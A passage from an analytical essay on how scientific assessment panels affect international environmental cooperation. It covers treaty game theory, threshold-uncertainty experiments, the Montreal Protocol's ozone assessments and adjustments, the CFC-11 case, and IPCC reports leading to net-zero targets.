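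Kolstad and Ulph reach a similarly gloomy conclusion even when all countries are alike and all learn the same thing. In their model nobody can force a country to join a treaty, and those that join do whatever is best for the members as a group. The ten-state model can illustrate this if the harm is certain but its size is unknown, so that each state that acts saves every state either 0.7 or 1.6, with equal chances. A treaty is stable when it has just enough members to be worthwhile, because a member that leaves then causes the others to stop acting and loses the benefit of their efforts.

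If nobody learns the size of the harm, states base their decisions on the average saving of 1.15. Six members would save 6.9 each at a cost of 6, while five would save only 5.75, so the treaty has six members. The expected total gain for all ten states is 33. If a panel announces the size before states decide whether to join, membership depends on how severe the harm is. Mild harm makes acting worthwhile only with nine members, and the total gain is 9. Severe harm makes it worthwhile with four, and the gain is 40. The average gain is 24.5, about a quarter less than without the panel. The loss comes entirely from the severe case, where six members would have produced a gain of 60. The treaty is smaller in that case because fewer members are needed to make acting worthwhile, and the other states can benefit without joining. Kolstad and Ulph likewise find that learning before joining raises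 expected membership but generally lowers total welfare.

This is a warning about one mechanism, not a forecast. It depends on treaties having the smallest number of members that can hold together, whereas many real environmental treaties include nearly every country. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*, argue that harmful learning is the exception. Better information helps members choose the right amount of action, but it also changes how members and outsiders respond to each other and reveals who gains and who loses, and either of these last two effects can be harmful. When the problem is that winners and losers are revealed, payments from winners to losers can solve it, and can even make differences between countries an advantage. Finus and Pintassilgo also cite earlier work by Raquel Fernandez and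 Dani Rodrik, who showed that people who can't tell whether they will gain from a reform may block it even when it is good for the group as a whole. Openness may also help. Andre, Finus and Sayin (2017), in *Endogenous Learning to Reduce Uncertainty in Climate Change*, find that when countries cooperate on cutting emissions, research that benefits everyone leads to larger stable treaties.

Breaking down a harm by country is therefore riskier for a panel than reporting that the harm is real, because it gives each government something to bargain over instead of giving them all the same information. In the estimates that Orszag and Dinan discuss, 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.93 per cent of its output and Europe's richer countries 2.83 per cent, but the United States only 0.45 per cent, and Russia would gain 0.65 per cent. A Russian negotiator who believed those figures would have less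 reason to sign an agreement. Still, withholding them would be hard to defend, because the countries with most to lose need them to prepare.

### Whether experts can change what states want

All these models assume that states know what they want and use a report to work out how to get it. Peter Haas, a political scientist, thinks this misses the main way science affects policy. On technical subjects, governments often don't know what their interests are, and they turn to experts to find out. In an influential 1992 article, Haas called the relevant experts an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise in a field and share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards of evidence and a policy they want adopted. As they advise ministers and take government posts, their view of the problem becomes the state's view. In the ten-state model, this would mean that experts partly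 determine the 6 and the 1. Haas's best-known case is the effort to clean up the Mediterranean. He argued in 1989 that countries such as Algeria, which had been wary of pollution controls, came to support them after marine scientists and their allies gained influence in government.

Experts plausibly shape governments' interests as well as serve them. The Council of Economic Advisers did something like this when it estimated how many American deaths ozone loss would cause and put a dollar value on them. But most of the evidence comes from cases where the experts got their way, and in those cases it is hard to tell whether they changed a government's interests or only pointed out interests it already had. Britain is a difficult case for Haas because it had access to the same ozone science as the United States but opposed strict controls for years, while its largest CFC producer stood to lose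 from them.

Haas's account also supports assessment panels less than it seems to. An epistemic community has a policy to promote and members in office who can promote it. A panel that is policy-relevant but non-prescriptive has no policy to promote, and its authors usually return to their universities when the report is finished. If Haas is right, a panel's influence may depend less on its report than on where its authors and readers work afterwards.

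Other critics object to the idea that researchers establish the facts, people then agree, and governments then act. Roger Pielke Jr., in *The Honest Broker* (2007), contrasts a town that learns of an approaching tornado with a dispute over abortion. Everyone in the town wants to survive, so information about the storm practically settles what to do, whereas more research will not bring together people who want different things on abortion. Pielke thinks that scientists who treat the second kind of dispute like the first end up arguing for a policy while appearing only to present facts, and that they would do better to widen the range of options that politicians consider. Silke Beck made a related criticism of the IPCC in 2011. She argued that when everyone assumes policy must follow from science, people who dislike the policy attack the science, and that the long dispute over whether humans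 were warming the planet pushed aside questions about how to adapt.

Both are right that facts cannot settle a conflict of values. But the tornado is also an easy case because people who take shelter save themselves. Ten states could agree fully on the facts and the goal and still do nothing if each one's effort mostly helped the other nine. Honest brokering would not solve that problem unless one of the options changed what each state gains by acting.

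### Games with a dangerous threshold

Fear of a catastrophe might change those gains without any regulator. Suppose the harm would cost each of the ten states 10, and all ten must act to prevent it. At p = 0.9, a state that sees the other nine acting will act too, because its expected loss from not acting is 9 and acting costs 6. Doing nothing is also stable, because one state acting alone achieves nothing, but states that can talk to each other should be able to settle on the better outcome. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) describes such a case as one where "nature herself enforces an agreement".

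The enforcement disappears if nobody knows where the threshold is. If the number of states that must act is equally likely to be any number from one to ten, each additional state that acts lowers the chance of harm by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 0.9 to the state, but acting costs it 6, so no state acts, as in the shared-benefit game.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student received €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips for the group, with up to ten available at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. A group in which everyone bought a fair share of 15 chips, at a cost of €6 each, finished with €32.50 per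 member. A group that bought nothing would have finished with €16 per member. Before buying chips, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. The instructions did not mention climate.

When students knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one member bought far fewer chips than promised. When only the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, no group avoided the loss, whether or not its size was also uncertain. Groups that did not know the threshold set higher targets, averaging about 166 chips, but bought fewer than 80, which was still more than the zero that theory predicts. The most common choice was to buy only the ten cheap chips, which resembles a government adopting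 only low-cost measures.

Students cooperated just as well when they did not know how bad the loss would be, but stopped cooperating when they did not know how much effort would prevent it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then varied how much the students knew about that threshold, with ten groups of ten for each range of possible thresholds.

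| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Members who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results for 150 and for 100–200 match those of 2012 and may come from the same groups, so they are not a separate confirmation. The middle rows provide the new evidence: cooperation collapses between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. Theory predicted a collapse above 15.8. In a range of w chips, one more chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/w and returns €0.05 to its buyer. An expensive chip is therefore worth its €1 only if 15/w is at least 0.95, so w can be at most 15.8.

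If governments behave this way, a panel could narrow a range for decades without any visible effect and then see a sudden response. The ranges for most real thresholds are still too wide for cooperation. In Barrett and Dannenberg's climate example, the danger level for carbon dioxide might lie anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. However, the widest range that still allows cooperation also depends on the stakes. By the same formula, a loss of €150 instead of €15 would let players tolerate a range ten times as wide, which would include the 100–200 game that every group lost. The failures at a loss of €15 therefore do not show that cooperation must fail whenever a threshold is uncertain. A panel could also bring about cooperation by convincing governments that the loss was far larger than they had thought.

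Real warnings usually arrive late, after years of uncertainty, and a newer experiment allows for this. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) put 240 people at an Australian university into groups of six for a ten-round game. Each person had $40 and stood to lose 90 per cent of whatever remained if the group paid in too little. Some groups knew that they needed $120. The others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, and some of these received a narrower range halfway through. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90 per cent raised at least $120, compared with 30 per cent of those that stayed uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 increased this only to 40 per cent. A warning of $108–132 increased it to 70 per cent, though with ten groups in each condition that difference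 could be chance. The more precise warning clearly increased what people paid in during the second half, but only two of those ten groups paid the $132, or $22 a person, that would have made them safe. A late report can therefore revive cooperation, but people still tend to contribute less than full protection requires.

These games are good evidence about incentives. In the 2012 study, the experimenters randomly assigned students to different levels of uncertainty, so differences between the participants are very unlikely to explain the contrast between eight successes and none. Similar students with the same chance to talk kept their promises in one game and broke them in another, which is a reason to doubt explanations of failed treaties that rely on a lack of goodwill.

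The games are much weaker as evidence about how often states would succeed. Nobody could lose their own money, and a few euros may matter less to a student than a national industry does to a minister. The players had equal wealth and faced equal losses, unlike India and Russia. They decided for themselves, while a government has to satisfy voters, companies and a legislature. They also believed what the experimenters told them about the threshold, while the hardest part of a panel's job is persuading readers who may not trust it. In this respect the games overstate how much information changes behaviour.

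The game is harsher than real negotiations in another respect, because the students could not fine a member who broke a pledge, shut that member out of anything valuable, or agree to change the rules. Governments can do all of these. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is too uncertain for countries to cooperate out of fear of crossing it, a treaty has to impose its own penalty. They cite the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with non-members.

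## The ozone record: assessment tied to a procedure for changing the rules

The Montreal Protocol is the standard example of scientific assessment leading to effective action. The treaty protects ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. Its member countries, called parties, must consult expert panels at least every four years, and can then tighten existing limits for every member without a new treaty. Scientists, governments and companies all contributed, and the order of events helps show who did what.

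### From a prediction to a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers liked these gases for spray cans, refrigerators and foams because they are not toxic, do not burn and hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

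Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The atom emerges unchanged and starts again, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had measured any ozone loss by 1974, although it had probably begun. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* reports simulations in which ozone in the upper stratosphere declined between 1950 and 1964 by about 11 times natural variability. At the time, nobody was tracking ozone globally at that height.

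American consumers cut their purchases of CFC sprays by more than half before federal agencies banned most of the remaining sprays in 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Switching to a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant cost almost nothing, so a warning was enough to change behaviour. CFCs had no such easy replacement in refrigerators, insulating foam or solvents for electronics, and growth in those uses brought world CFC production back to roughly its 1974 peak by the mid-1980s.

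Meanwhile the scientific estimates kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences calculated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at current rates. Its estimate was about 7 per cent in 1976, 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984, as chemists remeasured the key reactions. British government scientists reviewed much the same evidence in 1979 and stressed that the models were too uncertain to justify strict controls. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the effort, partly blames the failure of the early assessments on competition between them. Each came from one country or agency, so campaigners and manufacturers quoted whichever suited them, and no assessment had enough authority to settle even the points on which most scientists agreed.

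Negotiations reached a stalemate by 1984. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which most of them already had. The European Community wanted a worldwide cap on production capacity like its own, which was so far above actual output that no factory needed to cut back. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs.

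Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by about 40 per cent. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. In 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and several partners published a joint assessment by about 150 scientists from 11 countries. There was no rival international assessment to cite against it. The scientists found that CFCs in the atmosphere had nearly doubled in a decade. Holding emissions at the 1980 rate would still deplete the world's ozone by about 9 per cent in the second half of the 21st century, and growing emissions would deplete it much more.

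Governments agreed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. The negotiators chose not to consider the ozone hole because scientists did not yet know what caused it. Aircraft flying from Chile were gathering the decisive evidence about its cause that month.

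In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, over 100 scientists convened by NASA, concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole. It also found that ozone over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969. The 1987 treaty therefore responded mainly to predicted losses. The much stricter limits came later, after scientists had measured actual losses.

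### How the treaty links assessment to limits

Article 6 of the treaty requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels for this purpose. There are now three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers harm to health and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers substitutes and their cost. Each writes a major report every four years, which the parties receive before the annual meetings where they consider changes.

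The scientists control their own text. About 230 of them, from 30 countries, wrote and reviewed the tenth science assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), which is hosted by NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. At a meeting in Geneva, 74 authors, reviewers and invited experts approved the summary line by line, a job that governments share at the IPCC. Governments contribute earlier, by suggesting experts and setting questions. One 2022 question was how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone. The eleventh assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), followed the same routine. Its authors met in Geneva in July 2026. The summary has been published, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

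Article 2(9) lets the parties use the assessments to change the limits through an "adjustment". The secretariat circulates each proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and the parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt it. Originally, that two-thirds also had to account for at least half of total consumption, which favoured the biggest users. An amendment agreed in 1990 replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among the other parties. The parties have always reached consensus, but the possibility of a vote makes it harder for one government to hold out.

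An adjustment binds every party, including any that opposed it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces the clause that sets these terms. A government that objects can withdraw from the treaty but cannot stay in and opt out of the adjustment. Adjustments apply only to chemicals the treaty already covers. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

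Two more provisions change what countries gain by taking part. Article 4 bans trade with countries outside the treaty in the controlled chemicals and some products that contain them. A country that stayed out to keep making cheap CFCs would therefore lose most of its customers, and more as other countries joined. The ban works like the penalty in the ten-state model, and its effect came mostly from the threat of using it.

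Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India refused to join on those terms. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries incur by switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the Fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

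### How one finding became a binding cut

The 1989 science assessment is the clearest case of a panel's finding becoming law. The atmosphere then held about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, up from about 2 when the ozone hole first appeared. The scientists calculated that chlorine would at least double over the next century even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits. Closing the hole would require ending emissions of CFCs, halons (bromine compounds used to fight fires), and two solvents that the treaty did not mention, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. That same year, the technology experts reported that industry could stop nearly all its use of the five CFCs by 2000.

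On 29 June 1990, in London, the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. They did this by adjustment, and the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) entered into force for every party on 7 March 1991. At the same meeting they added the two solvents by amendment, but the amendment did not enter into force until August 1992, and then only for countries that had ratified it.

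| Preceding science assessment | Decision | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000; add two solvents |
| 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996; cap hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first substitutes |
| 1994 | Vienna, 1995 | Lower the HCFC cap; end methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2010 |
| 1994 | Montreal, 1997 | Bring the end of methyl bromide forward to 2005 |
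| 1998 | Beijing, 1999 | Limit HCFC production as well as use |
| 2006 | Montreal, 2007 | Bring developing countries' HCFC phase-out forward from 2040 to 2030 |
| 2014 | Kigali, 2016 | Phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare ozone but warm the climate |

Except where the table says otherwise, the dates for ending a chemical apply to industrial countries, which moved first.

The sequence of reports and cuts does not by itself show that the reports caused the cuts, because when panels report every four years, any decision will come shortly after an assessment. The legal wording doesn't show it either. The London text cites "assessments made pursuant to Article 6", and so do the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* in Vienna, which lowered the HCFC cap by replacing the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight". Since the treaty makes assessment the basis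 for any adjustment, that phrase would appear whether or not the scientists had persuaded anybody. London is better evidence because the decision matched the scientists' findings. They named particular chemicals and said that half-measures would not close the hole, and the parties then chose a full phase-out and added those chemicals.

### What the technology panel adds

Atmospheric scientists can calculate how far chlorine levels must fall, but they cannot tell a government whether a factory can clean circuit boards without CFCs. The technology panel answers such questions. Its members, who include engineers from companies that use the chemicals, sit on separate committees for refrigeration, foams and other uses.

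Electronics shows what this could achieve. In 1987 many manufacturers thought that CFC-113, their standard cleaning solvent, was almost impossible to replace. Engineers on the solvents committee compared alternatives, including cleaning with water or a solvent made from orange peel, and soldering methods that left no residue to remove. Some large companies had stopped using CFC-113 by the early 1990s, years before the treaty required it.

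Parson regards these committees as one of the treaty's most important inventions, because assessing possible cuts also helped make them easier. Members learned from competitors and tried out the results in their own organisations. By the next assessment, cuts that had looked ambitious often looked easy. In the ten-state model, the committees' work corresponds to lowering the cost of acting. This work differs a good deal from summarising published research, and a panel of academics would struggle to copy it.

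When a country requests an exemption to keep using a banned chemical, the panel also advises on whether an alternative exists, as it did for CFCs in asthma inhalers. It estimates how much money the Multilateral Fund needs too, which gives donors and recipients a common starting point for bargaining.

The obvious danger is that committee members will favor their employers. A company that has already switched to substitutes gains from a strict rule, while one that hasn't will want its engineer to find the substitutes inadequate. Putting competitors on the same committee helps because they can spot each other's exaggerations, but it works less well when the whole industry wants the same answer.

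### What happened to the ozone layer

By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere responds much more slowly because the gases already in it last so long. CFC-12 has a lifetime of over 100 years. NOAA reports in the 2022 assessment that the chlorine entering the stratosphere fell by 11.5 per cent between its 1993 peak and 2020, and the bromine by 14.5 per cent from its 1999 peak. Over Antarctica, ozone-depleting substances have declined by about a third since 2000, measured relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

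The 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Recovery is clearest in the upper stratosphere and over Antarctica in spring. It has not appeared in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, and scientists do not fully understand why.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades, with a maximum deficit of 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually large polar vortex, a ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. Someone who read only the news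 could have concluded that the treaty was working one year and failing the next. A recurring assessment helps by separating the long-term trend from the effects of year-to-year weather.

Scientists estimate what the treaty achieved by simulating a "world avoided", in which nobody limits CFCs. In the best-known simulation, published by Paul Newman and colleagues in 2009, emissions grow by 3 per cent a year, and the world loses 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and the 2022 assessment estimates that the treaty will have avoided 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with a world in which emissions grew by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year.

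The atmospheric science in these counterfactuals is sound, but they are doubtful as accounts of what would have happened. At 3 per cent growth a year, emissions in 2065 would be ten times those of 1987. Even without a treaty, governments would hardly have let half the ozone layer disappear without acting. The assessment describes its comparison scenario as extreme. The simulations show the size of the danger and set an upper limit on the treaty's effect. The panels' contribution must be smaller still, because it has to be measured against a treaty whose members had worse information.

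Newman estimates that if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000, the 2026 ozone hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger than its actual peak of 27.1 million. This narrower comparison changes only the chemistry, so it does not depend on guesses about what governments would have done over a century.

### The CFC-11 case

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was declining in the atmosphere much more slowly than expected. Their measurements implied that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes, after 2012. Governments had reported production close to zero for years, so the rise indicated that someone was breaking the rules.

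The data showed that the extra gas was coming from eastern Asia. Within weeks, investigators from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency and reporters from the *New York Times* found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China, to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The parties asked their science and technology panels to investigate, and Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut illegal plants.

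Global emissions dropped to about 45,000 tonnes in 2019 and again in 2020, which, according to NOAA, suggests that most of the unexpected emissions had ended. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the fall, plus or minus 30 percentage points. The illegal production will delay recovery by up to three years at the poles and about one year worldwide.

The case is a good test because the treaty's own reporting system gave officials no warning. Independent measurements by a long-running research network, rather than the panels, revealed the cheating. Journalists and campaigners added names and addresses, the Chinese state enforced the rules, and emissions fell within about two years. The panels turned scattered studies into an account that all parties accepted, including China, which by then had received more from the Multilateral Fund than any other country and had a reputation to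 protect. Locating the source was partly luck, because if the factories had been far from any monitoring station, scientists would have known that someone was cheating but not where.

Something close to that has happened with HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that escapes during the production of a refrigerant. In 2019 the atmosphere gained about 17,200 tonnes, while factory data and national reports implied only 2,200. The gap remained when the parties met in November 2026. They encouraged governments to share data voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis, but failed to agree on new monitoring stations in regions that lack them.

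### Competing explanations of the success

Some economists doubt that the treaty did much at first. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) studied CFC emissions in 61 countries between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty required any reductions. Many countries had already cut emissions substantially, and richer and politically freer countries had cut more. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the treaty largely wrote down what governments were willing to do anyway.

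Their study weakens the case for the treaty more than the case for the panels. If countries cut emissions before they had to, then information and public concern were changing behaviour without legal force, at least where cuts were cheap. But most of the period falls after the 1987 signing, when companies could see that limits were coming, so some of the "voluntary" cuts were probably preparation. Early cuts in rich countries also can't explain how the world got to 99.5 per cent. Developing countries' consumption was still growing, and the Fund and the trade ban gave them reasons to stop.

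Another explanation is industry support. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont, then the world's largest CFC producer, came to favour regulation because it expected to profit from selling substitutes. The argument has some merit, since CFCs had become a low-margin commodity and a ban would create a market for more expensive products. But the substitutes were themselves partly a product of expected regulation. DuPont had wound down its research on them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and it said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if the market justified the expense.

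DuPont's later reversal is also among the best evidence that an assessment can change an opponent's position. On 4 March 1988 the company's chairman told US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel announced its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Commercial considerations surely made the decision easier, but they changed much less in those three weeks than the evidence did.

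Historians disagree more about what produced the 1987 agreement. Parson gives much of the credit to the joint assessment of 1986, which ended the competition among national reports and gave negotiators a shared set of facts. The political scientist Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), argues that the science before Montreal was too unsettled to dictate a policy, and she rejects the account in which scientists agreed and then persuaded states. In her view the influential people were "knowledge brokers", often mid-level EPA officials, who chose which facts to emphasize. For example, they stressed the chlorine that would build up over decades rather than disputed forecasts of ozone loss. The ozone hole then made their case for precaution persuasive, even though negotiators had formally set the hole aside.

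The timing does not settle whether Parson or Litfin is right, because the discovery of the hole and the joint assessment came within about a year of each other and governments shifted after both. American power also played a part, as members of Congress proposed restricting imports from countries that did not control CFCs. Both accounts are compatible with the point that matters most for a new panel, that somebody has to carry findings into government and a single trusted report makes that easier. In Haas's terms, the brokers who did this were part of the epistemic community, but the panel alone was not enough.

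The treaty's exceptions give a better test, because the panels stay the same while the parties' interests vary. American strawberry and tomato growers used methyl bromide to fumigate soil and insisted that nothing else worked as well. When the phase-out took effect in 2005, the United States obtained exemptions covering more than a third of its former consumption. The technology panel had reviewed the requests, but its advice was not binding, and a powerful party with an organised lobby got most of what it wanted. The exemptions then shrank over the following decade, apparently because the panel's committee kept reviewing the requests each year as alternatives improved.

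The treaty exempts feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would fall. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put typical leakage at 3.6 per cent and found that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, a figure quoted in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). If the leaks continue at this rate, they could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, more than twice the longest delay from the illegal CFC-11. The science panel had already told the parties in 2022 that ending feedstock emissions would bring recovery forward by almost four years, but the exemption remains even though the parties have a procedure for acting on such evidence.

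## The climate record: what six rounds of reports changed and did not change

The climate treaties have nothing like the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own plan for cutting emissions, and other governments cannot tighten it. Since 1990, governments have received six rounds of IPCC reports and agreed three climate treaties, while the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by about two-thirds. The reports can have affected the climate only if they influenced what governments decided and those decisions influenced what people burned.

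### Reports and treaties in order

Most treaty steps followed a report by a year or two, but governments had usually begun the step before the report came out. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the reports caused the steps.

| Report | What followed | What came before the report |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1990 | Framework Convention, 1992 | In 1988 the UN General Assembly asked the panel what a convention might contain |
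| Second, 1995 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | In April 1995 governments agreed to negotiate limits for rich countries |
| Third, 2001 | United States rejects Kyoto, 2001 | In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against a treaty without commitments from developing countries |
| Fourth, 2007 | Copenhagen summit ends without a treaty, 2009 | Kyoto's limits were to run out in 2012 |
| Fifth, 2013–14 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | In 2011 governments set 2015 as the deadline for a new agreement |
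| Special report on 1.5°C, 2018 | Wave of net-zero targets, 2019–21 | The Paris conference asked for the report |
| Sixth, 2021–23 | First global stocktake, 2023 | The Paris Agreement scheduled the stocktake for 2023 |

In 1990 the panel's scientists calculated that emissions of long-lived greenhouse gases would have to fall immediately by more than 60 per cent to hold concentrations at that year's level. Two years later the Framework Convention asked rich countries only to aim to bring emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for missing the target. The General Assembly opened the negotiations about four months after the report, so the scientists may well have helped start them. The scientists had much less effect on the outcome, because the United States refused binding limits and the other governments wanted it to join.

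The order is partly reversed for Kyoto, because governments decided to negotiate binding limits eight months before the panel finished its second report. The report's likeliest effect came in July 1996, when American negotiators, who had opposed binding limits, announced at a conference in Geneva that they would accept them and cited the panel's findings. This change of position is better evidence of the report's influence than timing alone, but it is still not strong evidence. Governments often give scientific reasons for decisions they have made on other grounds, and Vice President Al Gore had wanted action on climate for years.

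Admirers of the panel tend to leave out its third and fourth reports. In January 2001 the panel first concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most recent warming. In March President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol. The White House then asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the panel's work, and in June the academy broadly agreed with it, but Bush did not change his position on Kyoto. The fourth report, in 2007, was firmer again and won the panel a share of the Nobel Peace Prize, but two years later the Copenhagen summit produced only a short political accord. In it, governments recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Politicians had chosen that limit and used the panel's authority to support it. The panel had never held such a view, because its rule against prescribing policy stops it from choosing a limit.

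### How a finding became a target

The fifth report has a better claim to have changed what governments aimed at. Earlier climate goals referred to the concentration of gases in the air or to the world's temperature, and no ministry controls either. In 2013 the panel's climate scientists gave prominence to a simpler relationship, in which warming from carbon dioxide is nearly proportional to all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted:

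warming ≈ 0.45°C × (total CO₂ emitted, in thousands of billions of tonnes)

The panel's best estimate in 2021 was that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted causes 0.45°C of warming. Because warming rises in proportion to total emissions, any limit on warming allows a fixed total of emissions, called a carbon budget, and warming from carbon dioxide continues until net emissions reach zero. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, five years of emissions total 200 billion tonnes and add about 0.09°C.

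*Reframing the climate debate* (Van Coppenolle, Blondeel and Van de Graaf, 2022) calls the fifth report "foundational" for this reason. A carbon budget turns an abstract temperature goal into one that a single country or company can adopt, namely net zero for its own emissions by a certain year. This matters for a diffuse risk because it gives each contributor a standard that outsiders can hold it to. The Paris Agreement accordingly calls for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century.

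Van Coppenolle and colleagues also credit campaign groups and the "Lionesses", an informal network of mostly female negotiators and advocates formed in 2013, with helping to get the idea into the treaty. They did much the same work as Litfin's knowledge brokers had done for ozone. Van Coppenolle and colleagues interpret events using a theory of how international norms spread, and say they are not giving a causal account.

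Small island states pressed for a 1.5°C limit in Paris and got it into the agreement as an aspiration. The conference then invited the IPCC to report on what 1.5°C would involve. In October 2018 the panel reported that meeting the limit would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Van Coppenolle and colleagues counted 24 countries that had adopted or were considering a net-zero target at the end of 2018, and almost 150 three years later. The later group accounted for 89 per cent of global carbon emissions.

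The link between the report and a law is clearest in Britain. Impakter's *Why UN Climate Science Must Keep Shaping Global Climate Policy*, an opinion article, describes Britain and France as legislating "right off the back of" the report, but that shows only that the laws came soon after it. For Britain, documents also record the steps in between. The Climate Change Act of 2008 lets ministers change the country's 2050 target when scientific knowledge has developed significantly, provided they first consult the Climate Change Committee, an independent advisory body. Ministers asked the committee for advice a week after the panel's report came out. The committee recommended net zero by 2050, which Parliament adopted in June 2019 in place of the old target of an 80 per cent cut. The Act set out how ministers could respond to new findings, rather like the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure.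 But the government had announced in April 2018 that it would seek this advice once the IPCC had reported, so the report may have determined the timing and the number more than the decision to act.

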